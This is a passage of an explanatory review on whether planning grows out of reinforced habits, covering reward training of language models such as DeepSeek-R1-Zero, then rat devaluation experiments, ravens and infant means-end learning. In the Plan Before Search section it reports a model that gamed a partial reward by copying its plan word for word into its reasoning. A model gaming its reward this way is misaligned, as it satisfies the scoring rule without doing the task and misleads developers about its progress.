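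### Training on correct answers

Developers usually strengthen self-evaluation by training a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward depends on the final answer, so nobody has to show the model how to reason.

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual step of first training it on worked examples. It used a short prompt to tell the model to reason before answering, and rewarded the model for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began.

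For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm, GRPO, scored each one against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ sets how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. If four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. $A_i$ applies to the whole answer, including any false starts before the model corrected itself. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem, so this kind of training needs a base model that sometimes succeeds.

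During training, the model's success rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer. The count of words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model was developing new ways of reasoning by itself.

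The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at about step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped then. The model may already have tended to reconsider its work and simply had more room to do so.

### Checking before any reward

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on 500 maths questions. It already produced a fair amount of self-reflection. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote that it was overthinking and started again. Nearly all the other base models they tested produced similar reflection. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but answers that contained reflection weren't necessarily more likely to be correct.

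They also found a reason not to treat longer answers as a sign of better reasoning. GRPO, as they describe it, divides each answer's score by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens therefore gets a quarter of the per-token penalty that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets. This favours long wrong answers over short ones, so answers can grow longer even if the model isn't learning to check them.

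Other studies also found that checking begins before models are trained with reward, though it may be rare. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found it in about 0.6% of pretrained models' answers to a standard set of 500 maths problems. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) followed the OLMo-2 models as they learned to predict text. They became better at pointing out errors as this training continued, and on one task they also began to correct them.

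Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. They examined 18 cases in which developers had applied reward training directly to a base model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the model still hardly ever wrote "wait". The results were different when the base model already used it:

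| Reward-trained model | Maths problems solved, before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B (the exception) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| MiMo-7B | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

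OLMo-3 acquired the word during mid-training, a stage that follows pretraining, when its developers added written-out reasoning to the data. Its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens. Of 14 models trained to imitate such reasoning, starting from base models that didn't use the word, 13 adopted it.

This is strong evidence about where the word "wait" comes from, but a model can check its work without writing it. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a model that, in one attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's result, learned complex self-correction without such exclamations. The accuracy gains are also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69% of a set of maths problems when given only the question, but none with DeepSeek's prompt. Some of the gains from reward may therefore come from the model learning to answer in the required format.

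Kou and colleagues tested self-evaluation more directly by giving models the opening steps of a solution, with or without an inserted arithmetic error. They looked for "wait", "hmm" or a similar word in the next two sentences. Reward training made these words a better indicator of whether the steps given to OLMo-3 contained an error. It also made the model more likely to use them overall, even when there was no error. In this case, reward seems to have changed how the model used a habit it had learned from text.

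### Giving a model the habits first

If reward can only strengthen reasoning habits that a model already has, giving a model those habits should help it improve. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

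They gave two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reward training. Both began with similarly low scores. Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. The researchers then looked for four behaviours in the models' answers:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or dividing a problem into smaller steps
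- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before the reward training began, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking.

That comparison could reflect any difference between the two models, so Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on Countdown solutions in which another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, displayed the four behaviours. Llama then improved as much as Qwen under reward training. It did equally well when every example solution was wrong but still showed the behaviours. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so the extra length alone didn't help.

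After Llama had learned all four habits, reward training made verification and backtracking more common but subgoal setting and backward chaining less common. In Countdown, trying combinations and rejecting failures may work well enough that the model doesn't need subgoals or backward chaining.

A player that writes "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and then tries something else has considered a step, predicted its result, compared that result with the target and changed course. This meets the three-part test of planning if the written reasoning influences the answer. The placeholder text failed, which suggests that the content of the reasoning matters.

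The researchers used another language model to label the behaviours, and Kou and colleagues found that this method can show the opposite trend to human labels. The results of the intervention don't depend on those labels, because the game has a definite right answer. But these results cover two small models and one game, so they can't show that every model needs these habits in advance.

Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on ordinary mathematical web pages selected to contain more of the four behaviours. This too let it match Qwen's improvement. The test of Schmied's view suggested earlier would remove text in which people plan and check. This experiment did nearly the reverse by adding such text, which made later learning from reward much more effective.

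### Does reward extend what a model can solve?

A model could learn to check from text and still use reward to discover strategies that nobody had shown it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, called pass@k, is the chance of getting at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt,

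$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reward training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

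In mathematics, programming and questions about images, Yue and colleagues found that reward-trained models did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had many attempts. On a set of science and maths problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On another maths test, one base model gave at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest questions it could solve, so it wasn't just guessing.

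Models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning could solve a wider range of problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that existing reward methods mainly make a model more likely to use reasoning it can already produce, while imitating a stronger model can teach it new patterns of reasoning.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that this measure can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts during training, its estimated chance of solving it in 256 attempts is already nearly 100%. More training on that problem can't improve the score, but it can make the model's answers less varied and leave it unable to solve other problems it could solve before.

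After ordinary reward training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve some problems that it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the model was trained only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight, its score over 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests. These updates made the wrong answers less likely, and so made other answers more likely, without ever reinforcing a correct one.

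The reply weakens the case that a lower overall score means no new ability, but its evidence comes from one model with 7 billion parameters. Failing a problem 256 times also doesn't prove that the base model couldn't solve it. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail all 256 about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues examine this sampling noise in a separate analysis.

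Evidence from inside a network also suggests that reward adds something. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features related to reasoning that were inactive early in reward training and active by the end. Others were already in the base model and grew stronger. The new features may combine older components, so they don't show that reward built a way of reasoning from nothing.

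Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as new. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sequence of words, so in principle reward never has to make an impossible answer possible. But a model that gets each of ten steps right 30% of the time will complete all ten only about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model completes the whole chain 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but nobody would have seen it complete the chain. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward produces new abilities this way, by improving simple steps until they combine into reasoning that was absent before.

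Most recent reviews conclude that the effect of reward depends on what the base model can already do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that reward mainly sharpens behaviour on problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour near the limits of its ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes many of the conflicting results to how well the base model already suited the task. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) says it remains unclear whether reward can teach entirely new skills. *Ring-Zero* (2026) leaves this open even at very large scale, because it reports emergent reasoning after reward training on a trillion-parameter base model but expects models of that size to bring richer abilities from pretraining.

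### Reliable steps before strategy

Reward might improve simple responses before strategies, as the heuristics-first view predicts. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report this order in eight models, some of which also process images.

To separate strategy from routine work, Wang and colleagues collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. Phrases such as "let's try a different approach" belong to these groups because people and models use them on many kinds of problem. They counted every token in such a phrase as planning and everything else, including arithmetic and formatting, as execution.

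Early in reward training, the models quickly became more certain of their execution tokens. Later, they used a wider variety of strategic phrases while their answers grew longer and more accurate. The multiplication in the ten-step example plausibly explains this order. A good strategy rarely earns reward if the steps that carry it out usually fail, so reward can't consistently reinforce it until those steps are reliable. Similarly, the baby gains little from turning towards the juice until she can grab it.

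The two phases overlapped, though, and in some stronger models the first was short or missing. The base models could write strategic phrases from the start, having learned them from human solutions, so the study shows the order in which parts of the models' reasoning improved under reward rather than the order in which they first appeared.

The phrases are also an imperfect sign of planning. A model can announce a different approach without predicting where it will lead, and a greater variety of such phrases doesn't necessarily mean better choices. The curves stayed much the same when Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the phrases, so the result doesn't depend on the exact list, though it still depends on treating stock phrases as evidence of strategy.

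In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the order of learning directly. They trained models to answer questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. In their study, planning means dividing the question into ordered sub-questions before the first search, and refining means condensing the retrieved documents into a short summary for later steps.

The main reward depended on the answer. When an answer was completely wrong, a model could still earn some reward for following the format and for reasoning about the sub-questions it had planned. With one version of this extra reward, the model learned to copy its plan word for word into its reasoning, and training collapsed after about 90 steps. Qian and colleagues prevented this by giving no further reward once the two texts overlapped by a moderate amount.

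Qian and colleagues compared the two orders on Qwen2.5-3B-Base. When the model learned to refine first and then to plan, training was stable and its score rose to 0.69. When it was trained to plan first, its score briefly reached 0.55 and then fell to 0.10. They think the model couldn't use its plans properly because it hadn't learned to extract what it needed from the documents. They report that training both skills at once also led to collapse, but their curves show only the two sequences.

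Refining first wasn't enough for every model. The instruction-tuned version of the same model gave answers that varied too little for reward training to find better ones. It wrote plans in the right format but didn't follow them. Qwen3-4B-Base trained well for about 50 steps before its output became erratic and its score collapsed. The evidence that refining must come first is therefore limited to the one model that could learn both skills through reward alone.

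Models that first learned by imitation did not need this sequence. Qian and colleagues trained other models to imitate 4,500 successful examples from the model that had learned both skills. After further training by reward, all 12 models they tested could plan. On questions needing several searches, they scored on average 5.3 percentage points higher than versions trained to refine without planning. Examples from the small model worked slightly better than examples from one with 72 billion parameters, perhaps because the larger model reasoned in ways the others couldn't reliably reproduce.

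One model's planning therefore depended on a skill that reward had strengthened earlier. This supports the practical claim, but refining a document is a more complex skill than the if-then responses in Pope and Turner's account. The other models acquired both skills by imitation before their own reward training started, so planning doesn't always require an earlier stage of reinforcement.

### Imitation, reinforcement or both?

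DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model learned by imitating text, and it already re-examined and restarted its work before DeepSeek rewarded any of its answers. Reward then made this behaviour more frequent and probably more useful, and may have led the model to combine familiar steps into solutions that the base model would almost never have found. The language-model evidence doesn't support the claim that self-evaluation has to grow out of reinforced heuristics.

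Reinforcement has a larger role once training by reward has begun. In weaker models, it may have to make routine steps reliable before it can improve their choice of strategy. Better pretraining or suitable examples can also help make those steps reliable, which is why this first phase can be short or missing in stronger models.

The effects of human text and reward are becoming harder to separate in newer models. Developers now train base models partly on reasoning written by other models, and reward may have shaped some of that reasoning. A new base model can then learn, by imitation, a way of checking that an older model improved through reward. To find out what human text alone provides, researchers would need base models whose training text contains no output from reward-trained models.

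## Which comes first in animals, goal-directed action or habit?

Experiments since the 1980s have mostly found that a rat learning to press a lever for food presses at first because it expects the food, and only later from habit. If planning grows out of reinforced heuristics, habit should come first. Rats are better evidence about the natural order of learning than language models, which start from text written by people who already plan. An experimenter can also count every reward a rat earns on a new task.

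### From goal-directed pressing to habit

Drummond and Niv (2020) compare what two old theories of learning predict about a rat that no longer wants the food it gets by pressing a lever. If Thorndike was right that reward strengthens a response to a situation, the rat should keep pressing when it next encounters the lever. His rival Edward Tolman thought that animals learn what their actions produce, in which case the rat should press less as soon as it stops wanting the food.

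Adams and Dickinson tested this in a 1981 experiment, described in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. To devalue the pellets for one group, the experimenters let the rats eat them and then gave an injection that made them ill. A second group got the pellets and the injections at separate times. When tested afterward, the first group pressed less than the second. The effect was specific to the food the rats had worked for. As *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) explains, devaluing the pellets they had earned reduced pressing more than devaluing another kind they had received for free.

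In *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation* (1982), Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after the pellets were devalued. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets, so their goal-directed action had become habit with practice.

Passing a devaluation test doesn't show that the 100-pellet rats could compare whole courses of action. It also doesn't rule out a short habit stage at the very beginning. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes a task in which the lever slides into the cage as a signal to start pressing. Rats were sensitive to devaluation after a single session but quickly lost that sensitivity with further training. They had some preliminary training before that session, though, and a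 brief habit stage could have begun and ended then. A devaluation test also shows only which kind of control is dominant at the time, so a rat could be learning both kinds from its first rewarded press.

Damage to different brain regions can disrupt either habit or goal-directed action in rats. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments on the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that researchers associate with habit. Rats with damage there learn to press a lever fairly normally, and their pressing remains goal-directed even after long training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, instead press from habit even after moderate training.

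Rats can therefore learn a goal-directed action without a working habit system for that action. This counts against the idea that planning in a task must always grow out of a habit in the same task. It is weaker evidence against the general claim that planning must grow out of reinforced heuristics, because the damaged rats may have kept other responses they learned earlier in life.

### Why practice might favour habit

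Daw, Niv and Dayan explain the change between goal-directed and habitual control by how well each uses experience. They treat the rat as having two controllers that learn side by side, one that searches through a learned model of the task and one that looks up a stored value for each action. For each choice, the rat uses whichever controller's estimate is less uncertain.

Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then put its head into a food tray. After long training, pressing and entering the tray each have a stored value of 1. An experimenter then makes the food worthless to the rat, away from the lever. Let the learning rate be 0.5, and suppose that the food still arrives when the rat presses. The values of the two actions change as follows:

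| Rewarded trials since devaluation | Planner's value for pressing | Stored value for pressing | Stored value for entering the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The planner computes that pressing leads to food and that the food is worth nothing, so its value for pressing falls before the rat touches the lever again. The stored value for pressing doesn't change on the first trial, because changes in value spread back one step at a time, as they did between the driver's two junctions. The same delay gives the planner an advantage at the start of training, because the planner can value the lever after a single rewarded trial.

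Daw and colleagues assume that each step of search adds some error, because a brain can't follow every branch accurately. Suppose, with invented figures, that after long practice every stored value has an uncertainty of 0.012. The planner has an uncertainty of 0.005 from its limited experience, plus 0.005 for each step it searches. Entering the tray is one step from the food, so the planner's uncertainty is 0.010, and it stays in control. Pressing the lever is two steps away, so the planner's uncertainty is 0.015, and control passes to the stored value.

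This also reproduces the finding that, even after long training, rats enter the tray less often when the food has lost its value, although they keep pressing the lever. The evidence for this finding is thinner, since in one key experiment the effect was statistically reliable only when the researchers combined several groups. The account also explains why rats often remain goal-directed when two actions earn different foods. Their experience is then spread over more possibilities, which impairs the stored values more than the planner.

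Daw and colleagues' model fits the general pattern of results, not exact rates of pressing. Other accounts can produce the same pattern. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, for example, derives it from the idea that planning is more accurate but slower than habit. Daw and colleagues also give their simulated rat a search procedure from the beginning, so their model explains why a rat that can already plan should do so early in a task, but not how it came to be able to plan.

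Some results don't fit a simple handover from one controller to the other. In monkeys relearning which response to make, neural activity changed faster in the striatum than in the prefrontal cortex, and the researchers suggested that the striatum might learn first and then train the cortex. Daw and colleagues reply that this part of the striatum may belong to the planning system. Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, analysed four sets of data from 553 people doing the two-step task. Planning weakened as the two systems' estimates of how much better one option was than the other grew further apart, although the researchers had expected people to plan more when the systems favoured different options. The gap between the estimates was closely tied to the difference in value each system assigned to the options, so the cause is uncertain.

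### Habits as compressed behaviour

A newer model doesn't start with a planner and a store of values. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, begin with an agent that has to earn reward while keeping its behaviour easy to describe. The agent has two recurrent networks. A control policy $\pi$ chooses its actions, and a simpler default policy $\pi_0$ tries to predict those choices. Training increases

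$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\big[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)\big]$$

The first term is the expected reward. $L(\pi_0)$ measures the complexity of the default policy, $L(\pi \mid \pi_0)$ measures how far the control policy departs from it, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily both are penalized.

Suppose a rat has learned to press, and the food then starts to arrive whether it presses or not. Its best control policy would now be to press 10% of the time. If training was short and the default policy still gives pressing a probability of 50%, the penalty for departing from the default is 0.37 nats. If long training has raised the default to 95%, the penalty is 2.38 nats, more than six times as large. The agent will therefore be slower to give up pressing after long training, as real rats are. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the default policy from their simulated agent, it adjusted more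 quickly.

In this model, the flexible network learns which actions work and the simpler one gradually copies it, so habits summarise earlier flexible behaviour. Those habits then help with new problems. In a navigation task, agents trained this way found the shortest path to new goals in fewer attempts than agents without the pressure towards simplicity. This gives some support to the practical claim that heuristics make later learning easier, although these heuristics were themselves copied from more flexible behaviour.

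However, the control policy isn't necessarily a planner. It is a network trained by reward, and it can respond flexibly without searching through consequences. On the two-step task, the control policy chose like a planner and the default policy like a model-free learner only under carefully chosen settings. Under many other settings, both networks showed mixed patterns, and sometimes the default policy looked more like the planner. So the model gives a good reason for behaviour to become simpler with practice, but weaker support for the idea that planning in particular comes first.

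### Learning what an outcome is worth

A rat that knows pressing a lever brings food must still learn from experience how much it wants the food at a given level of hunger. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then made them less hungry. The rats' pressing didn't detectably change unless they had previously eaten the pellets while they weren't hungry. Experience also matters when the need increases. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, found that making rats thirstier increased their work for a sweet drink only if they had tasted it before in that thirstier state.

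Illness, too, can fail to change an animal's actions right away. In experiments that Balleine and colleagues review, thirsty rats pressed a lever for a sucrose solution in a single session and then had one injection that made them ill. They later pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again in the meantime. Dickinson and Balleine concluded that the rats had to taste the sucrose and find it unpleasant before the illness could lower the value they used when deciding whether to press. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

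Robert Rescorla, however, found that pairing a reward with illness just once was enough to reduce the action that earned it, without the rats tasting the reward again. His rats pressed a lever for one reward and pulled a chain for another. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close the action was to the food. In the cages they had used earlier, rats had to push open a panel after pressing the lever, while Rescorla's rats could reach the food directly.

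To test this, they trained 16 rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Half became ill immediately after the sucrose session and half six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the taste. The next day, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action and had no effect on the second. The change in value seems to directly influence actions next to the reward, while earlier actions depend on what the rat has learned from tasting the reward.

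This fits poorly with part of Byrnes's account, in which a person's current nausea immediately makes a plan to order cake less attractive. In rats, a change in bodily state had this immediate effect on the last step before the food, but often not on earlier steps, which are more like ordering cake.

A rat must experience an outcome to value it properly, so an important part of its planning comes from earlier reward. From that experience it learns how good sucrose is when it is thirsty or ill (the $R$ in the model-based equation), not how to respond to a particular situation. Planning can therefore depend on past rewards without growing out of habits.

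Daw and colleagues explain the same results differently, suggesting that the rat's planning system may already have an estimate of the new value, but one too uncertain to override the stored value. Tasting the food again makes the estimate more certain. If they are right, rats with damage to the habit system shouldn't need the second taste, whereas the usual theory implies they should. Their account may also help explain a later result from the hunger experiments, in which rats with long training did press less once they had eaten more of the pellets while full.

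### How much practice makes a habit?

Actions don't become habits after a fixed number of rewards. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) compares two procedures from Bouton's laboratory. When rats could press a lever freely throughout a long session, they formed a habit after earning about 360 rewards. When pressing was rewarded only during a 30-second tone, their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards.

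Half of the tones passed without a reward. When Bouton's group made sure that every tone came with at least one reward, while keeping the total number of rewards the same, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once they can be sure of the result. But when the sliding lever was the signal, rats formed habits whether or not the reward was certain, so predictability can't be the whole explanation.

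Reward schedules may matter as well. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that earned alcohol on a schedule in which faster pressing brought more of it. After at least 100 sessions, they still pressed less right after drinking alcohol than right after drinking sugar water. Some became more sensitive to this devaluation with further training.

Habits are also reversible. Giving rats an unexpected kind of food, or moving them to a different cage, can make a habitual action goal-directed again. Disabling the infralimbic cortex, another region at the front of the brain, can do the same. So the rats must have remembered what pressing produces, even while that knowledge didn't influence their behaviour. Bouton compares this with extinction, in which an animal stops responding but doesn't forget what it learned.

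Researchers have struggled to show that practice produces habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), by Sanne de Wit and colleagues, describes five failed attempts, including two to repeat the only earlier success. In that earlier study, people used patterns on a screen to work out which key would earn them M&M's or Fritos. One group trained for a single session and another for six sessions over three days. Both groups then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, but the longer-trained group kept pressing for it anyway. De Wit and colleagues didn't find this effect of training when they repeated the study. In their other experiments, they used more abstract rewards and told people that an outcome had lost its value. They suspected that such instructions encourage people to think about their goals.

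Four laboratories tried again in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (Pool and colleagues, 2022), but longer training had no clear effect across the four. Hardwick and colleagues had more success by limiting thinking time, in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019). People practised pressing particular keys for particular symbols, and the experimenters then swapped the keys for some of the symbols. After several days of practice, people often pressed the old key when they had to respond almost at once, but pressed the right one when they had a little longer. They had formed habits that an ordinary test would have missed, because it would have given them time to override those habits.

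If habits can form without showing in behaviour, they could in principle be present early in training, hidden by goal-directed control. The usual order in rats would then be the order in which the two systems control behaviour, which may differ from the order in which the animal acquires them. To find out which it acquires first, researchers would need to run a test like Hardwick's during the first few trials.

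### Stored values or ready-made sequences?

Dezfouli and Balleine argue that habits in general are sequences of actions that a planner chooses as a unit. A driver who turns left out of habit may have chosen "drive to work" when she got into the car and then made the turns without considering each one, rather than having learned that turning left is good. She doesn't evaluate individual turns while the sequence is running, so she can miss a change that affects only one of them.

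On this view, planning comes before habit in a stronger sense than in Daw, Niv and Dayan's account. A habit is a plan that has become fixed through repetition, and a planner still has to select it. This could also explain why rats that press a lever for a long time without getting food can return to goal-directed action. The sequence presumably breaks up into single actions, each of which the rat can evaluate again.

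Morris and Cushman found evidence for both kinds of habit in the same people. In two experiments with their version of the two-step task, players planned with ready-made sequences but also repeated single actions because reward had followed them. Sequences therefore can't fully replace stored values as an explanation of habit. Morris and Cushman assume that stored values are a fair model of habit. Others dispute this, since people can repeat an action merely because they have done it often.

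### Ravens that seem to plan

Choosing a tool for later use looks like a much more demanding form of planning than pressing a lever. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath taught ravens to open a food box with a stone. They took the box away and later offered the birds a tray of objects that included the stone. The ravens usually picked the stone, and they used it when the box came back. The ravens also saved tokens to exchange with a person for food, and they succeeded even with delays of up to 17 hours. Ravens don't regularly use tools or trade in the wild, so they are unlikely to have inherited these particular skills.

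Johan Lind challenged this interpretation in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018). He simulated a learner that stores one value for making a response to an object and another for the object itself. Objects gain value when food regularly follows them, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. The simulated learner had the same training and tests as the ravens and produced much the same results without predicting anything.

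For instance, suppose food from the box is worth 1, and the stone has gained a value of 0.8 because the bird used it to get that food during training. A small piece of food on the tray is worth 0.3. The learner takes the stone whether the box will return in fifteen minutes, the next day or never, even though its choice looks like patience and foresight.

Lind's simulation shows that the experiment can't distinguish a planner from a learner with well-trained heuristics, but it doesn't prove that ravens fail to plan. A devaluation test could help. A raven that plans should lose interest in the stone if, before choosing, it eats its fill of the food in the box or learns that the box is permanently gone. Lind's learner would still prefer the stone until it had picked it several times without reward.

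### When planning would pay in evolution

The order in which goal-directed action and habit appear within a task is separate from the order in which they evolved. Simple learned responses probably evolved long before anything like mammalian planning. Mugan and MacIver suggest a reason in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators in complex naturalistic environments* (2020), where they ran simulations of prey that had to reach safety while a predator hunted them. Some prey worked through possible moves and the predator's responses before acting, while others relied on habit.

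Planning helped prey most where they could see far and scattered obstacles gave them places to hide, as in a savannah. It helped little in open country or dense cover. It also helped little when prey could see only a short way, as animals usually can in water, because by the time they saw the predator they had few useful options left. Vertebrates that moved onto land could see much further through air than through water, so they may have been the first for which the benefits of elaborate planning outweighed the drawbacks. This argument is about when evolution would have favoured planning, and fossils can't show whether the animals planned.

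The argument is consistent with habits having evolved before goal-directed action, but it doesn't follow that each animal must develop them in that order. A young mammal inherits its ancestors' evolved brain but not the habits they learned. If that brain includes a working planner, the animal could plan as soon as it knew enough about its surroundings.

Adams's experiment can't settle this either. The rats were new to the lever, but they had already spent weeks finding food, exploring their cages and learning which movements brought them what they wanted. During that time, reward may have built heuristics that later helped them plan. An animal that plans before it forms a habit on its hundredth task might have begun life with only reflexes and simple learned responses. To find out, researchers would have to give devaluation tests to very young animals and repeat them as the animals grow up.

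## Which comes first in children?

Psychologists have given devaluation tests to children as young as 14 months, and simpler learning tests to babies a few weeks old. These experiments come closest to testing Pope and Turner's story about juice, in which reward trains a baby to grab reflexively before the baby can plan.

### What reward teaches a baby

Reward changes what babies do within their first few months. In one common experiment, a researcher runs a ribbon from a baby's arm or leg to a mobile above the crib, so that moving the limb moves the mobile. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2019) reviews what happens when the ribbon is on one arm. Two-month-olds start moving all four limbs more, three-month-olds move both arms more, and four-month-olds move only the arm with the ribbon more. Credit assignment seems to become more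 precise with age, as the moving mobile goes from strengthening movement in general to strengthening only the movement that caused it.

From four or five months, babies repeat movements that have interesting effects, such as shaking a rattle. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that means-end action, or doing one thing to bring about another, grew out of such repetitions. *A Pragmatic Turn in the Study of Early Executive Functions* quotes his description of his son Laurent at six months. Piaget put a sheet of paper on the hood of Laurent's bassinet, which had a string hanging from it. When Laurent couldn't reach the paper, he shook himself and waved his arms, as he always did at distant things. Then he seemed to look for the string, and pulled it harder and harder while staring at the paper. Just as the paper was about to fall, he let go of the string and grabbed it. He did the same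 several more times.

The heuristics-first view predicts this order. Laurent tried his usual response first, and if he had pulled the string before to shake the hood, he was now using an old movement for a new purpose. But he was one baby, and his father couldn't compare him with a baby who had never pulled a string.

### Is pulling a cloth a plan?

Piaget also believed that babies approaching their first birthday don't understand that an object moves with whatever it is resting on. Willatts disputed this in *The stage-IV infant's solution of problems requiring the use of supports* (1984). His nine-month-olds chose the support that would bring them a new toy over one that would bring a familiar toy. They also removed a barrier to get at a toy on a support, and ignored the support when the toy wasn't on it. Six-month-olds chose at random.

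Experience may make this ability appear slightly earlier. Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) cite experiments in which eight-month-olds pulled a cloth to get a hidden toy without training, while seven-month-olds learned to do so with training. This somewhat supports the practical claim that earlier learning helps, although the training may have taught the younger babies only to pull cloths.

Babik, Baraldi Cunha and colleagues (2019), in *Means-end problem solving in infancy*, followed 23 babies from six to 24 months. By their criteria, at 6.9 months babies began to intentionally pull a towel to get an object, but they didn't intentionally turn a turntable to get one until 10.8 months. Both tasks involve moving a support to bring the object closer, so the gap of nearly four months suggests that babies don't acquire a general planner that works at once on every problem, and that they also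 have to learn what each movement does.

Fagard, Rat-Fischer and O'Regan (2014), in *The emergence of use of a rake-like tool*, doubt that the early successes involve planning. They suggest that a baby may automatically pull any cloth she sees with a toy on it. Older babies make larger arm movements, which drag the cloth further, and are more likely to notice the toy moving at the edge of their vision. Their success would then improve with age even if they never intended to get the toy.

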